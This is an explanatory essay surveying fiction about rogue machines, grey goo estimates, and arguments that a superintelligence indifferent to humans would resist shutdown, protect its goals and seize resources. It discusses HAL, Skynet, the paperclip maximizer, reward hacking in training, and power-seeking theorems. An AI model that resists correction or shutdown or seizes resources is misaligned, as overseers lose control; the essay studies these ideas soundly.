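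Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) is a love story that ends with a similar departure. Theodore, a lonely man, falls in love with Samantha, his new operating system. She reads, learns and befriends other systems of her kind. When he asks how many people she is talking to at that moment, she says 8,316, of whom she loves 641. The systems write an upgrade that frees them from ordinary hardware, and they all leave together. Samantha compares her conversations with Theodore to a book she loves but must read so slowly that the gaps between the words have become almost endless. Scott and Yampolskiy call the film one of the least apocalyptic failures in fiction, since most of the humans change for the better. Samantha still leaves Theodore, however, even though he needs her and she cares for him.

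In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI called Wintermute needs people only to break the legal and physical locks that stop it from growing, and it hires a group of criminals for the job. Once free, it merges with a second AI, contacts another mind of its own kind in a nearby star system, and leaves human affairs as they were.

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published from 1987 to 2012, enormously intelligent machines called Minds stay with people and run everything in their society. The Culture consists of trillions of human-like people, not from Earth, who live on spaceships and vast artificial habitats. Nobody has to work, most illness has been eliminated, and people live for centuries and spend their time on games, parties, love affairs, study and dangerous sports. For most of the Culture's history, each generation of Minds has been designed by earlier Minds. In *Consider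 Phlebas* (1987), only a few dozen of the trillions of people can match a Mind's judgement by intuition, and the Minds treat them as a valued curiosity.

Humans in the Culture are unnecessary both for work and for the upkeep of the machines, yet the Minds plainly value their lives highly. Banks still showed the relationship as unequal. In *The Player of Games* (1988), machines manipulate a champion game player, partly through blackmail, into entering the contest that decides who rules a cruel empire. They are right about the empire, and he benefits from the journey, but they don't ask his permission. Horza, the main character of *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Culture's enemies because he thinks a society run by machines has no future for living things. He makes his case in the novel, but he loses.

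Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956) follows a series of great computers over trillions of years. Each designs and builds a better successor, while human minds gradually merge with the machine. The last computer outlasts the stars and then creates a new universe. The computers improve slowly enough for people to keep up, so there is no intelligence explosion.

### The Cylons

Television has told the Cylons' story twice, and a machine's reason for attacking people changes completely between the two versions.

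In the first *Battlestar Galactica*, which Glen A. Larson created in 1978, the Cylons are another species' machines. A reptilian race built them and then died out, leaving a robot army that has fought the Twelve Colonies of humanity for a thousand years. The Colonies believe that they are about to sign a peace treaty. A human traitor, Baltar, has helped to arrange an ambush instead, and the Cylons destroy the Colonies. The surviving warship Galactica leads a fleet of refugees in search of a lost colony called Earth. Commander Adama says that the Cylons hate humans for loving freedom and asking questions. Nobody in the story made the machines that threaten them or has any responsibility for what they want, so the series is closer to an invasion story than to *R.U.R.*

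Ronald D. Moore's version of *Battlestar Galactica* began as a miniseries in 2003 and ran until 2009. In it, humans built the Cylons as workers and soldiers. The Cylons rebelled, fought a long war, signed an armistice and vanished for forty years. When they return, some of them look human, down to their blood and cells. There are twelve of these models, most with many copies, and a few live among people without knowing that they are Cylons. One model, Number Six, seduces the scientist Gaius Baltar and gains access to the Colonies' defence computers. The Cylons then shut down the fleet and bomb every inhabited planet. Galactica escapes the shutdown because its commander had refused to let anyone network its computers, and it protects the roughly 50,000 people who survive out of billions.

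The Cylons are motivated partly by resentment at their servitude and partly by religion. Most of them believe in a single God who has given up on humanity and chosen them instead. In an early episode, one Cylon argues that parents have to die before their children can come into their own. The Cylons don't need people as workers, engineers or a source of power. The human-looking Cylons don't need children to survive either, because when one dies, its memories pass to a new body on a nearby ship.

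But the Cylons want children, because their God has commanded them to multiply. Their attempts to conceive with one another fail. On the occupied planet Caprica they attach captured women to machines in what the survivors call farms, and this fails too. Some Cylons conclude that conception requires love. A Cylon named Sharon has orders to make a stranded human officer called Helo fall in love with her. She falls in love with him as well, changes sides and gives birth to a daughter, Hera.

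The robots in *R.U.R.* also kill their makers before discovering that they can't reproduce, but they need only a formula, which one man could have written down. The Cylons need humans to conceive children with them, and coercion appears to prevent this. The biology is doubtful, since conception doesn't require affection, but it means that the Cylons, unlike the machines in most of these stories, can get what they want from humans only by treating at least some of them well.

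They begin to disagree about the rest. A Six and a copy of Sharon, both of whom have loved humans, persuade the others that the slaughter was a mistake. The Cylons then try to live alongside the survivors on a planet called New Caprica, but they arrive as rulers, and the experiment ends in bombings, torture and mass arrests. Later the Cylons split over their own servants, the metal soldiers called Centurions. The human-looking models have fitted the Centurions with devices that limit their thinking, because they fear a rebellion like the one humans faced. One faction removes the devices, and civil war follows.

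The losing side joins the human fleet. Together they destroy the station on which all resurrection depends, so every Cylon death is now final. The Cylons had wanted children for religious reasons, but now they need them to survive. The last humans and their allies settle on prehistoric Earth, and the Centurions leave as free beings. A scene set in the present day identifies Hera as an ancestor of everyone now living, so the two sides have merged and neither has replaced the other. The same scene ends with footage of modern robots, and two observers wonder whether people will repeat the cycle.

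### Androids

An android is a machine or manufactured being made to look and behave like a human. Stories about androids are often about what separates a person from a good copy, and the copy may have more reason to fear people than people have to fear it. Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, credits HAL with giving people the idea that they could lose control of their machines, and uses the replicants of *Blade Runner* as the example of AIs that nobody can tell from humans.

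Ridley Scott based *Blade Runner* (1982) on Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968). In the film, a corporation grows replicants, artificial people of flesh and blood, for slave labour on other planets. They are stronger than humans and at least as clever as the engineers who design them. The engineers expect replicants to develop emotions of their own, so they limit the latest model's lifespan to four years. The law bans replicants from Earth, and the police kill, or "retire", any they find there. To identify one, an officer asks disturbing questions and watches the subject's eyes for signs of empathy.

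Roy Batty and several other replicants return to Earth to ask the head of the corporation for longer lives. He tells Roy it can't be done, and Roy kills him. Deckard, a policeman, hunts the others down, shooting one in the back as she runs away. In their final fight, Roy saves Deckard from falling to his death, then dies because his four-year lifespan is over. The humans in the story made thinking beings to use for a few years and discard, whereas Roy has no plan to replace humanity. Dick was less sympathetic to the androids. In his novel, some of them cut the legs off a spider one by one to see how many it needs.

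Scott had already used an android in *Alien* (1979). The crew of a cargo ship, the Nostromo, answer a signal and find a creature that attaches itself to a man's face. Ash, the science officer, breaks quarantine to let the victim back on board. As the creature kills the crew one by one, an officer named Ripley discovers a secret order from the company that employs them to bring it home for study and to treat the crew as expendable. Ash tries to kill her, and the others find out that he is a machine when they knock his head off. Ash says he admires the creature because it has no conscience, but he was obeying the company, which had decided that the crew were expendable.

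David, the android in *Prometheus* (2012), also obeys his owner, but he has his own opinions about serving humans. He travels with an expedition looking for the beings who created humanity. When he asks one of the scientists why people made him, the man says they did it because they could. David asks him to imagine how disappointing it would be to hear that from his own creator. Soon afterwards he slips an alien substance into the man's drink to see what happens. By *Alien: Covenant* (2017), David has killed the creators' whole population and is breeding monsters from what remains of them. He regards humans as a dying species that does not deserve to start again, and he takes control of a ship carrying 2,000 sleeping colonists because he needs bodies for his experiments.

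Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), is stronger than his crewmates and calculates far faster, but he wants to be human. He paints, keeps a cat and practises telling jokes. In the episode "The Measure of a Man" (1989), a scientist wants to take him apart to build thousands like him, and a hearing must decide whether Data is property. Captain Picard argues that thousands of Datas with no right to refuse would be a race of slaves. The judge rules that Data may choose for himself. Here, too, the danger is that humans will treat androids as worthless, rather than the reverse.

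Data and David each have a counterpart of the same design. Data's maker built an earlier android, Lore, with human emotions, and Lore betrayed his colony to a creature that devoured it. In *Covenant*, David meets a later model, Walter, whose makers gave him less imagination because David had made people uneasy. The two androids in each pair are about equally intelligent, and the more human one is the killer. Čapek's robots also became dangerous when Dr Gall made them more like people. These writers evidently thought pride and resentment more dangerous than intelligence, though that may only reflect their experience of people.

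*The Electric State* (2025), a film by Anthony and Joe Russo, is similarly sympathetic to robots that nobody could mistake for humans. In its alternative 1990s, cheerful machines that began as theme-park mascots have become a workforce, demanded rights and lost a war. People won by steering drones with their minds through a headset, then exiled the surviving robots to a walled desert. Many humans now spend their days wearing the headsets while the drones do their work. Machines have made these people idle, as in Forster's story, but the exiled intelligent robots did not cause this.

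### The works compared

The table sets nine of these works, or series of works, beside four from before 1950.

| Work | Machines' motive | Do they need people? | Do they improve themselves? | What becomes of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Machine Stops" (1909) | None | Yes, for repairs | No | They die when the Machine fails |
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Hatred of their masters | Yes, for the formula | No, a human alters them | Robots kill all but one |
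| "The Last Evolution" (1932) | Defence against invaders | No | Yes, in a rapid series | The invaders kill them |
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Orders to keep people from harm | No | No | They live in enforced idleness |
| *Colossus* (1966, film 1970) | Orders to prevent war | Yes, as builders | Yes, it designs a successor | They obey under threat |
| *2001* (1968) | Conflicting orders, fear of disconnection | No | No | HAL kills four of five astronauts |
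| *Golem XIV* (1981) | Interest in higher things | Hardly | Yes, by risky steps | They carry on without it |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Self-defence | Hardly, a few as slaves | It learns fast | Most die, and the rest fight back |
| Culture novels (1987–2012) | Affection | Hardly, a few as agents | Yes, over generations | They live long and well |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | War, then energy | Yes, for power | Yes, before the story starts | They live in a simulation |
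| *Battlestar Galactica* (2003–2009) | Revenge and religion | Yes, for children | Yes, between the wars | About 50,000 survive and merge with Cylons |
| *Her* (2013) | Interest in higher things | No | Yes, very fast | The machines leave them |
| *The Final Reckoning* (2025) | Its own survival | Yes, to enter a vault | Not in the plot | They escape narrowly |

In seven of the thirteen works, the machines have little or no need of people, and most of these machines do not kill them. The exceptions are HAL and Skynet, which both fear being switched off. The machines that do need people exterminate, enslave or threaten them, or let them die. These are famous works and not a representative sample, so the count is not evidence of how real machines would behave. But readers who take the fear of being unnecessary from these stories are adding something that is mostly absent from the plots.

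Hardly any of these machines destroy people out of indifference. They fear, hate, use, love or obey people, and even Golem lectures to them. One exception is in Frank Lantz's computer game *Universal Paperclips* (2017), where the player is an AI that makes paperclips and destroys humanity in the process. Lantz took the premise from a philosopher's thought experiment rather than from earlier fiction.

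An intelligence explosion is rarer still. Machines improve themselves in seven of the works, but only "The Last Evolution" and *Her* depend on rapid improvement, and the machines harm no one in either. HAL doesn't become more intelligent during *2001*, and the Cylons improve offstage during the forty years of armistice. Writers have a practical reason to avoid the subject, because a mind as far above people as Vinge imagined would leave the human characters with nothing useful to do. The film *Transcendence* (2014) attempts it anyway. A dying scientist uploads his mind to a computer, copies himself across the internet and makes himself steadily more capable, until his former friends defeat him with a computer virus, although a mind able to rewrite itself should have anticipated that attack.

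## Grey goo

Grey goo is a swarm of tiny self-copying machines that turns living matter into more copies of itself. The machines need no more intelligence than a bacterium, so they could take the Earth from people without outthinking them. The idea comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat anything could spread like pollen and reduce all life to dust within days. He added that machines able to displace life might still be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass.

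### Drexler's arithmetic

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's description of the machine. Its main part is an assembler, a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. The instructions are bumps on a molecular tape, which a reader turns into movements of the arm. Conveyors bring in fuel and building material, and the arm adds about a million atoms a second to its product, roughly the pace of a fast enzyme. The assembler can build a copy of itself if the tape describes the whole machine, including the tape.

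Drexler estimated that the machine's parts would contain under 150 million atoms, most of them in a simple computer, then assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms a second, the machine would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to copy itself. Because every copy also builds copies, the population would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. If only the first machine built copies, it would make 36 in that time.

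The table continues the sum, assuming that all the atoms are carbon, so that each machine weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms.

| Time | Doublings | Machines | Combined mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 tonnes |
| 29 hours | 106 | 8 × 10³¹ | 1.6 trillion tonnes, more than all the carbon in living things |
| 38 hours | 138 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 7 × 10²¹ tonnes, more than the Earth |

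After ten hours the swarm would weigh less than a grain of rice, and little more than a day later it would outweigh the Earth. Drexler knew that this could not happen, and remarked that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before. By the same calculation, the descendants of a single bacterium that weighs a trillionth of a gram and divides every twenty minutes would outweigh the Earth in about 44 hours. Bacteria have existed for more than three billion years without doing so, because they run out of food or something eats them. Doubling shows only how fast a population could grow if nothing limited it. The calculation leaves out the energy the machines would need, the material they would consume and the heat they would give off.

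### Freitas on heat and hunger

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to quantify these limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He called the process "ecophagy", the eating of the environment. He thought the smallest machine capable of it would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. In theory, such machines could consume all living matter in about 10,000 seconds, or under three hours.

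The machines would target living things because they supply both carbon and energy. Ordinary rock contains very little of either. The plants and animals on an average square metre of land hold about as much usable chemical energy as ten cloudless days of sunlight. Freitas wrote that living matter would be "a valuable ore to be mined for carbon and energy". Some other ingredients are scarce, though. Published designs for molecular machines used so much sulphur that gathering enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

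Distance would slow the machines too. Machines drifting on the wind from a single place would need about a month to cover the Earth. Releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes. The three-hour catastrophe therefore requires a worldwide attack, whereas an escape from one laboratory would leave weeks to respond. Freitas also thought an accident very unlikely, because designing a machine that can digest every kind of living thing would take long and deliberate work.

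The most important limit Freitas identified was heat. With foreseeable methods, building a kilogram of machine would release about 100 million joules. The last doubling would release the most heat because it would convert half of all living matter. If it took twelve days, the average temperature at the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water, and the heat would cook the living matter the machines fed on. To keep the warming to about 4°C, which Freitas took as roughly what climatologists would notice immediately, the machines would have to spread the work over about 20 months. That threshold was generous, since a sudden rise of even half a degree would stand out in modern records.

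Heat would begin to slow the swarm early on. In one of his examples, the machines copy themselves every 100 seconds and the Earth's average temperature is capped at 27°C. They reach that limit after converting only a thousandth of one per cent of living matter, and the remaining 17 doublings take about seven months. A swarm slow enough to go entirely unnoticed would need many years, and new plants might grow faster than it could consume them.

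The figure for waste heat is the weak point in this calculation. Drexler had calculated that nearly reversible chemistry might release a thousandth as much heat, in which case the final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the oceans. Nobody had a design that efficient. Freitas also noted that even after aeons of evolution, plants take in about 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. His estimate is reasonable for early machines, but it is not a physical limit.

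Freitas also considered "gray dust", airborne machines that would run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from carbon dioxide instead of starting with living things. In the fastest case, the dust would dim the sun by one per cent after 1.85 days and block it completely after two days. That leaves about three and a half hours between the first clear sign and darkness. Growth would then slow down because the machines would shade one another. Freitas proposed clearing the sky with a fleet of tiny, non-replicating robots that would drag a fine net through the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. Defenders would have to build the fleet in advance, with technology as advanced as the attacker's.

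An attacker might also let the machines multiply quietly and then switch them from copying to killing. Freitas calculated that five trillion of them, weighing about 40 grams in all, could kill a person in one second. Defenders would do best to strike during the quiet phase, while the machines still had to devote their effort to growing. He recommended constant infrared monitoring by satellite, research into defences, and an immediate international moratorium on experiments with nonbiological foraging replicators.

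Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, objected to any such shield. His essay in Wired that spring had called for giving up such research. Freitas and Merkle replied that a ban would fail and mainly hold back the responsible groups who would otherwise develop defences. Their reply has some merit against a ban that only careful groups obey, but it does not show that a planet-wide fleet of defensive robots would be safe.

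### The alarm of 2000 to 2004

Joy's essay took the idea well beyond engineers and science fiction readers. Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that it introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had been discussing for decades. One of them was the ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, which published an 80-page report on nanotechnology, *The Big Down*, early in 2003. The group wanted a worldwide moratorium on research until safety tests were in place. Grey goo was a small part of its case. The group pointed out in *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* (2003) that only four pages of the report dealt with molecular manufacturing. The rest covered matters such as the health effects of very small particles, jobs and monopolies.

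Prince Charles ordered several copies. Times Higher Education's *IoP invites prince to meet 'grey-goo' experts* (2003) mentions reports that he had asked to meet scientists from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to discuss the risks. Newspapers then reported that he was afraid of grey goo. Highfield's Spectator article *Small cause for concern* (2003) described swarms of nanomachines as the Prince's "great worry". The Prince said that he had never used the expression "grey goo", and The Independent concluded that the papers had all got this wrong. By then the chairman of the House of Commons science committee had told him not to interfere.

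Scientists were mostly dismissive. Time's *Little Worries* quotes a researcher in molecular self-assembly who called the idea of nanobots taking over biological systems "absolutely silly". Many in the field were more afraid that a panic would stop useful work. The row helped prompt the government and the Royal Society to set up an inquiry. At one of its workshops, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants thought that self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Since every bacterium is a self-replicating machine made of molecules, this claim is more plausible for the hard, diamond-like robots that Drexler had in mind than for self-replicating nanorobots in general.

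The inquiry's report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), was published by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering in July 2004. It called for urgent research into the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment. It discussed grey goo only in an annex, having found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating mechanical nanomachines in the foreseeable future. Earlier that month, the Prince had published an article warning of harm like that done by the drug thalidomide, as Lean (2004) reported in *Prince warns against new 'thalidomide' disaster*. ETC Group praised him in *The Precautionary Prince II* (2004) for setting aside "the fictional notion of 'grey goo'".

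Drexler had already tried to end the fear. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which the Institute of Physics announced in a press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). In 1986 Drexler had assumed that molecular manufacturing would rely on small machines that each carried everything they needed to copy themselves. He and Phoenix argued that a desktop factory would be simpler and more efficient. Its tiny machines would be fixed in place and work on purified chemicals supplied from outside. The factory could make the parts for a second factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but none of its machines could get loose and use leaves as raw material.

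In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that the hysteria had diverted attention from serious matters, such as competition between states. Phoenix and Drexler still wanted a ban on dangerous replicators, which seemed physically possible. They expected few people to want such a replicator, because it would be hard to build and of little use, and they thought nanotechnology would produce other weapons sooner. This argument addresses the fear of an accident better than the fear of sabotage, since a saboteur might want a replicator that is useless to a manufacturer.

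Engineers can also deliberately design a replicator that can't work on its own. Freitas and Merkle favour a "broadcast architecture", in which an outside computer sends the machines their instructions, and a "vitamin architecture", in which the machines need an ingredient that people must supply. Like the key that the islanders had to turn each morning to keep their power station running, the vitamin makes the machines depend on people, but it protects people only as long as nobody designs a machine that works without it.

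### Swarms in fiction

Science fiction had versions of this story long before Drexler, though the best-known ones differ from his in important ways. In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), underground automatic factories keep supplying the survivors of a nuclear war with goods they no longer want, and use up the raw materials that people need to start producing for themselves. The survivors trick two of the factories into fighting over a scarce metal. The fighting wrecks them, but in the ruins the survivors find one factory still shooting out capsules full of tiny machinery. The machinery from one burst capsule is already building a miniature factory. Like Jack Williamson's humanoids, the factories are trying to serve people and are not hostile to them.

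Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) is closer to grey goo. A spaceship lands on a desert planet to find out what happened to its sister ship, whose crew died despite having plenty of food. The scientists work out that alien visitors left robots there millions of years earlier. The robots competed for energy and materials, and the large, clever ones lost to insect-like metal specks, which are harmless singly but gather into clouds when disturbed. A cloud's magnetic field can wipe the memory of a person or a computer, and it scrambles even the expedition's most powerful fighting machine. The specks do not eat anyone, and they drove out the life on land without understanding that it was there. On this planet intelligence was a handicap, the opposite of what I. J. Good expected.

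Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985) begins with a similar accident but gives the swarm a mind. Vergil Ulam, a biologist, has turned some of his own white blood cells into computers. When his employers order him to destroy them, he injects them into himself to smuggle them out of the laboratory. They multiply, become intelligent and rebuild his body, then spread to other people and dissolve most of the population of North America into a single living mass. The cells preserve the minds of those they absorb, and some of these people seem content. Unlike a mindless swarm, Bear's cells value the people whose bodies they consume.

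Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002) came out during the public alarm, and the University of Toronto Magazine names it as a novel built on Drexler's idea. Its flying swarms grow more dangerous as they evolve, whereas Drexler's replicators would be dangerous even if they only made exact copies of themselves.

### Copying and improving

Grey goo and an intelligence explosion both feed on their own results, since replicators build more replicators and better designers can design better ones still. But the replicators copy a fixed design, so the time a doubling takes never gets shorter. At 1,000 seconds each, 138 doublings take 38 hours. If each generation also redesigned itself to copy in nine-tenths of the previous generation's time, the doublings would take 1,000 seconds, 900, 810 and so on, and even an endless series would add up to only 10,000 seconds. Real machines would first hit some physical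 limit or run into the shrinking gains that could also stop Good's explosion.

Freitas's satellites would detect a swarm by its heat unless a human designer had anticipated the problem, because the machines could not learn of it themselves. A superintelligence could, and it could then look for cooler chemistry or a way to blind the satellites. Grey goo is therefore easier to analyse than a superintelligence, and probably easier to stop.

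People would fare much the same with grey goo as with a superintelligence that gives their lives no weight, such as the hypothetical machine that makes paperclips. In both cases, they are either material or obstacles. Grey goo has no use for people's work and does not form opinions about them. Living humans contain roughly a ten-thousandth of the carbon in living things, so a swarm would lose almost nothing by sparing them, but it would do so only if someone had programmed it to.

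## The view that superintelligent machines would be indifferent to humans

Defenders of this view argue that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity without having any opinion of it, much as a builder who digs foundations kills the worms in the soil. They reject the machine of the films, which hates, fears or judges people. The best-known statement of the view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, quotes him as saying that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

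### From a chess robot to an argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess could be dangerous. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, describes how the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Even without a survival instinct, a robot that can foresee the effects of its actions has a reason to do all these things, because it plays no chess while it is off and plays better with more computing power. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro complained that his nine-year-old nephew could follow this logic, while members of his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

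He also argued that a machine able to rewrite itself would make its preferences consistent. Suppose it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, paying for every trip, and anyone who notices can keep taking its money. According to a theorem in economics, an agent avoids such losses only if it acts as though it gave every outcome a score and chose the action with the highest expected score. The machine would therefore work out its scoring rule, called a utility function, and protect it from change, because a future version with a different rule would pursue different goals.

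In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) divided the reasoning into two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent's intelligence can vary independently of its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

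Bostrom developed the case in *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares wrote a popular version, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They stressed that engineers now train AI systems instead of writing their goals line by line, so a machine may have goals nobody chose. They are much more confident than Bostrom. He wrote that people cannot "blithely assume" that a superintelligence would respect human interests, whereas Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that everyone's death was "the obvious thing that would happen".

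The whole case has five premises:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, including goals that leave people out.
2. Almost any final goal gives a machine reasons to survive, keep its goal and gather resources.
3. Human bodies, and the land, water and energy that people live on, are resources.
4. People might interfere by switching the machine off, changing its goal or building a rival.
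5. The machine is so far ahead of people that they cannot stop it.

If all this is true and the machine's goal leaves people out, the machine will probably take what they need to live or get rid of them as a precaution.

### The paperclip machine

Bostrom's most famous example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He also imagined machines that count the grains of sand on a Philippine island or calculate the digits of pi. He chose silly goals because nobody could mistake them for malice.

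Suppose a company installs the paperclip machine to run its factory. Its goal counts only paperclips, so human lives have no weight in its decisions from the first day. Nobody notices, because the machine needs people to mine ore, repair equipment and keep the electricity on, and it treats them well enough to get this help. It then learns to do every job better than the staff. People are now unnecessary for work, though they may be rich and comfortable. Once it has built mines, power stations and repair robots that run without people, they are unnecessary to the machine too. It cares about them no less than before, but it has lost its only reason to cooperate. Bostrom wrote that once such a machine expects to do better by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". If a machine has always needed people, its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that its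 goals are good.

The remark about atoms exaggerates how useful human bodies would be. An adult contains about four grams of iron, enough for a few paperclips, and in about ten minutes the world's steelworks produce as much iron as all living people contain. People's surroundings would be far more useful to the machine. Without touching anyone, it could starve humanity by covering farmland with solar panels, or overheat the planet with its factories.

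A machine that people can still switch off has Skynet's reason to attack them, but it might lose. Once nobody can stop it, it has much less reason to fear interference. Defenders of the argument can answer that people who built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. That gives the machine a reason to stop people from building computers. It could do this by killing them, though a machine so far ahead would presumably have other ways.

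### Could a superintelligence keep such a silly goal?

Many people feel that a truly intelligent machine would see that paperclips are not worth a human life. Müller and Cannon (2021) turned this feeling into an argument in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They think writers on AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses. When these writers say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. When they say that intelligence can be combined with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. General intelligence includes the ability to question one's ends. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win.

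Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. Writers on AI risk expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can reason about its power supply would not also consider whether its goal is a good one.

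*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) had earlier argued that a chess program could never decide to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because its goal has meaning only within the set of moves that its designers gave it to search. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro was describing machines that can predict how their actions affect the world. Together, the two objections imply that a machine is either too narrow to be dangerous or broad enough to be wise.

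The mathematician Olle Häggström answered that being able to think about a wider range of things does not make a machine wiser. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström imagines the paperclip machine considering whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would lead to, so it nearly always keeps the goal it has. It can understand the claim that killing everyone is bad, but the claim is false by its own standard, and greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept false claims.

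He allows for odd exceptions. A stronger AI might capture the machine and threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. It might also promise to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine obeys. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would preserve more paperclips.

Häggström admits that his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal. That assumption would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them, and knowing them compels a mind to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if they are true, people might not be safe. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure, in which case a moral superintelligence might convert all available matter, including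 people, into whatever feels pleasure most efficiently.

Häggström's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. To escape human control, a machine has to plan well and predict what people will do, and it can understand their morals without sharing them, as a con artist understands honesty. But he shows only how a machine with one fixed goal would reason. Few people have such a goal, and machines trained on human writing may not have one either.

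A more recent paper, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025), disputes the claim that machines would protect their goals. It argues that instrumental rationality only requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it never neglects a goal it has. A critic replied on the paper's LessWrong page that engineers may well build machines that score every future state of the world by their present values and maximise the expected total. A machine of this kind that now values paperclips would count a future without them as a loss, even if its future self would not mind. The critic thinks such machines are likely because people are roughly like this. Southan and colleagues may be right about what rationality requires, but a machine built this way would protect its goals anyway.

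### From useful to catastrophic

The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds could exist. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with almost any goal are physically possible. It does not follow that engineers are likely to build a dangerous one, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for inferring the second claim from the first. Bostrom had a separate reason for worry, that a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than human values. This argument was more persuasive when people expected programmers to write the goal in code.

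The philosopher David Thorstad discusses the modern form of this worry in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Training can reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, an agent that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see put a bucket over its head. An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. One that had trained to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue, but he argues that these systems were very simple and that an error must be enormous to threaten humanity. For example, a machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goal without being a threat to humanity.

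He also asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer as fast as possible. It answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because defenders of the indifference view already expect a clever machine to know the right answer, and doubt only whether it would care. Better evidence comes from how models act when they have real tasks and tools.

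The argument from instrumental convergence has a similar gap, because a machine would not necessarily pursue everything that would help it. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. A superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

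To test the general claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random from all possible ones. Her desires are a list of scores, one for each way the world could turn out. He then asks whether she is more likely to choose some kinds of action than chance would predict, which means a probability above 1/n when she has n options. He finds that she leans towards actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve her desires, and actions that give her more choices later. He finds no general lean towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's fears only weakly.

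A simple example shows the preference for later choices. One door leads to a single outcome, and another leads to a room with three more doors, each with its own outcome. If Sia scores the four outcomes at random, her favourite is behind the second door three times out of four. In 2021, the computer scientist Alexander Turner and his colleagues published theorems based on related reasoning, in which most goals favour keeping options open. If being switched off counts as a single outcome, most goals then favour staying on. But if Sia cares about what happens in the world after she is switched off, switching her off also leads to many possible outcomes, and the advantage of staying on may disappear. Thorstad (2024) raised five challenges to theorems of this kind in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

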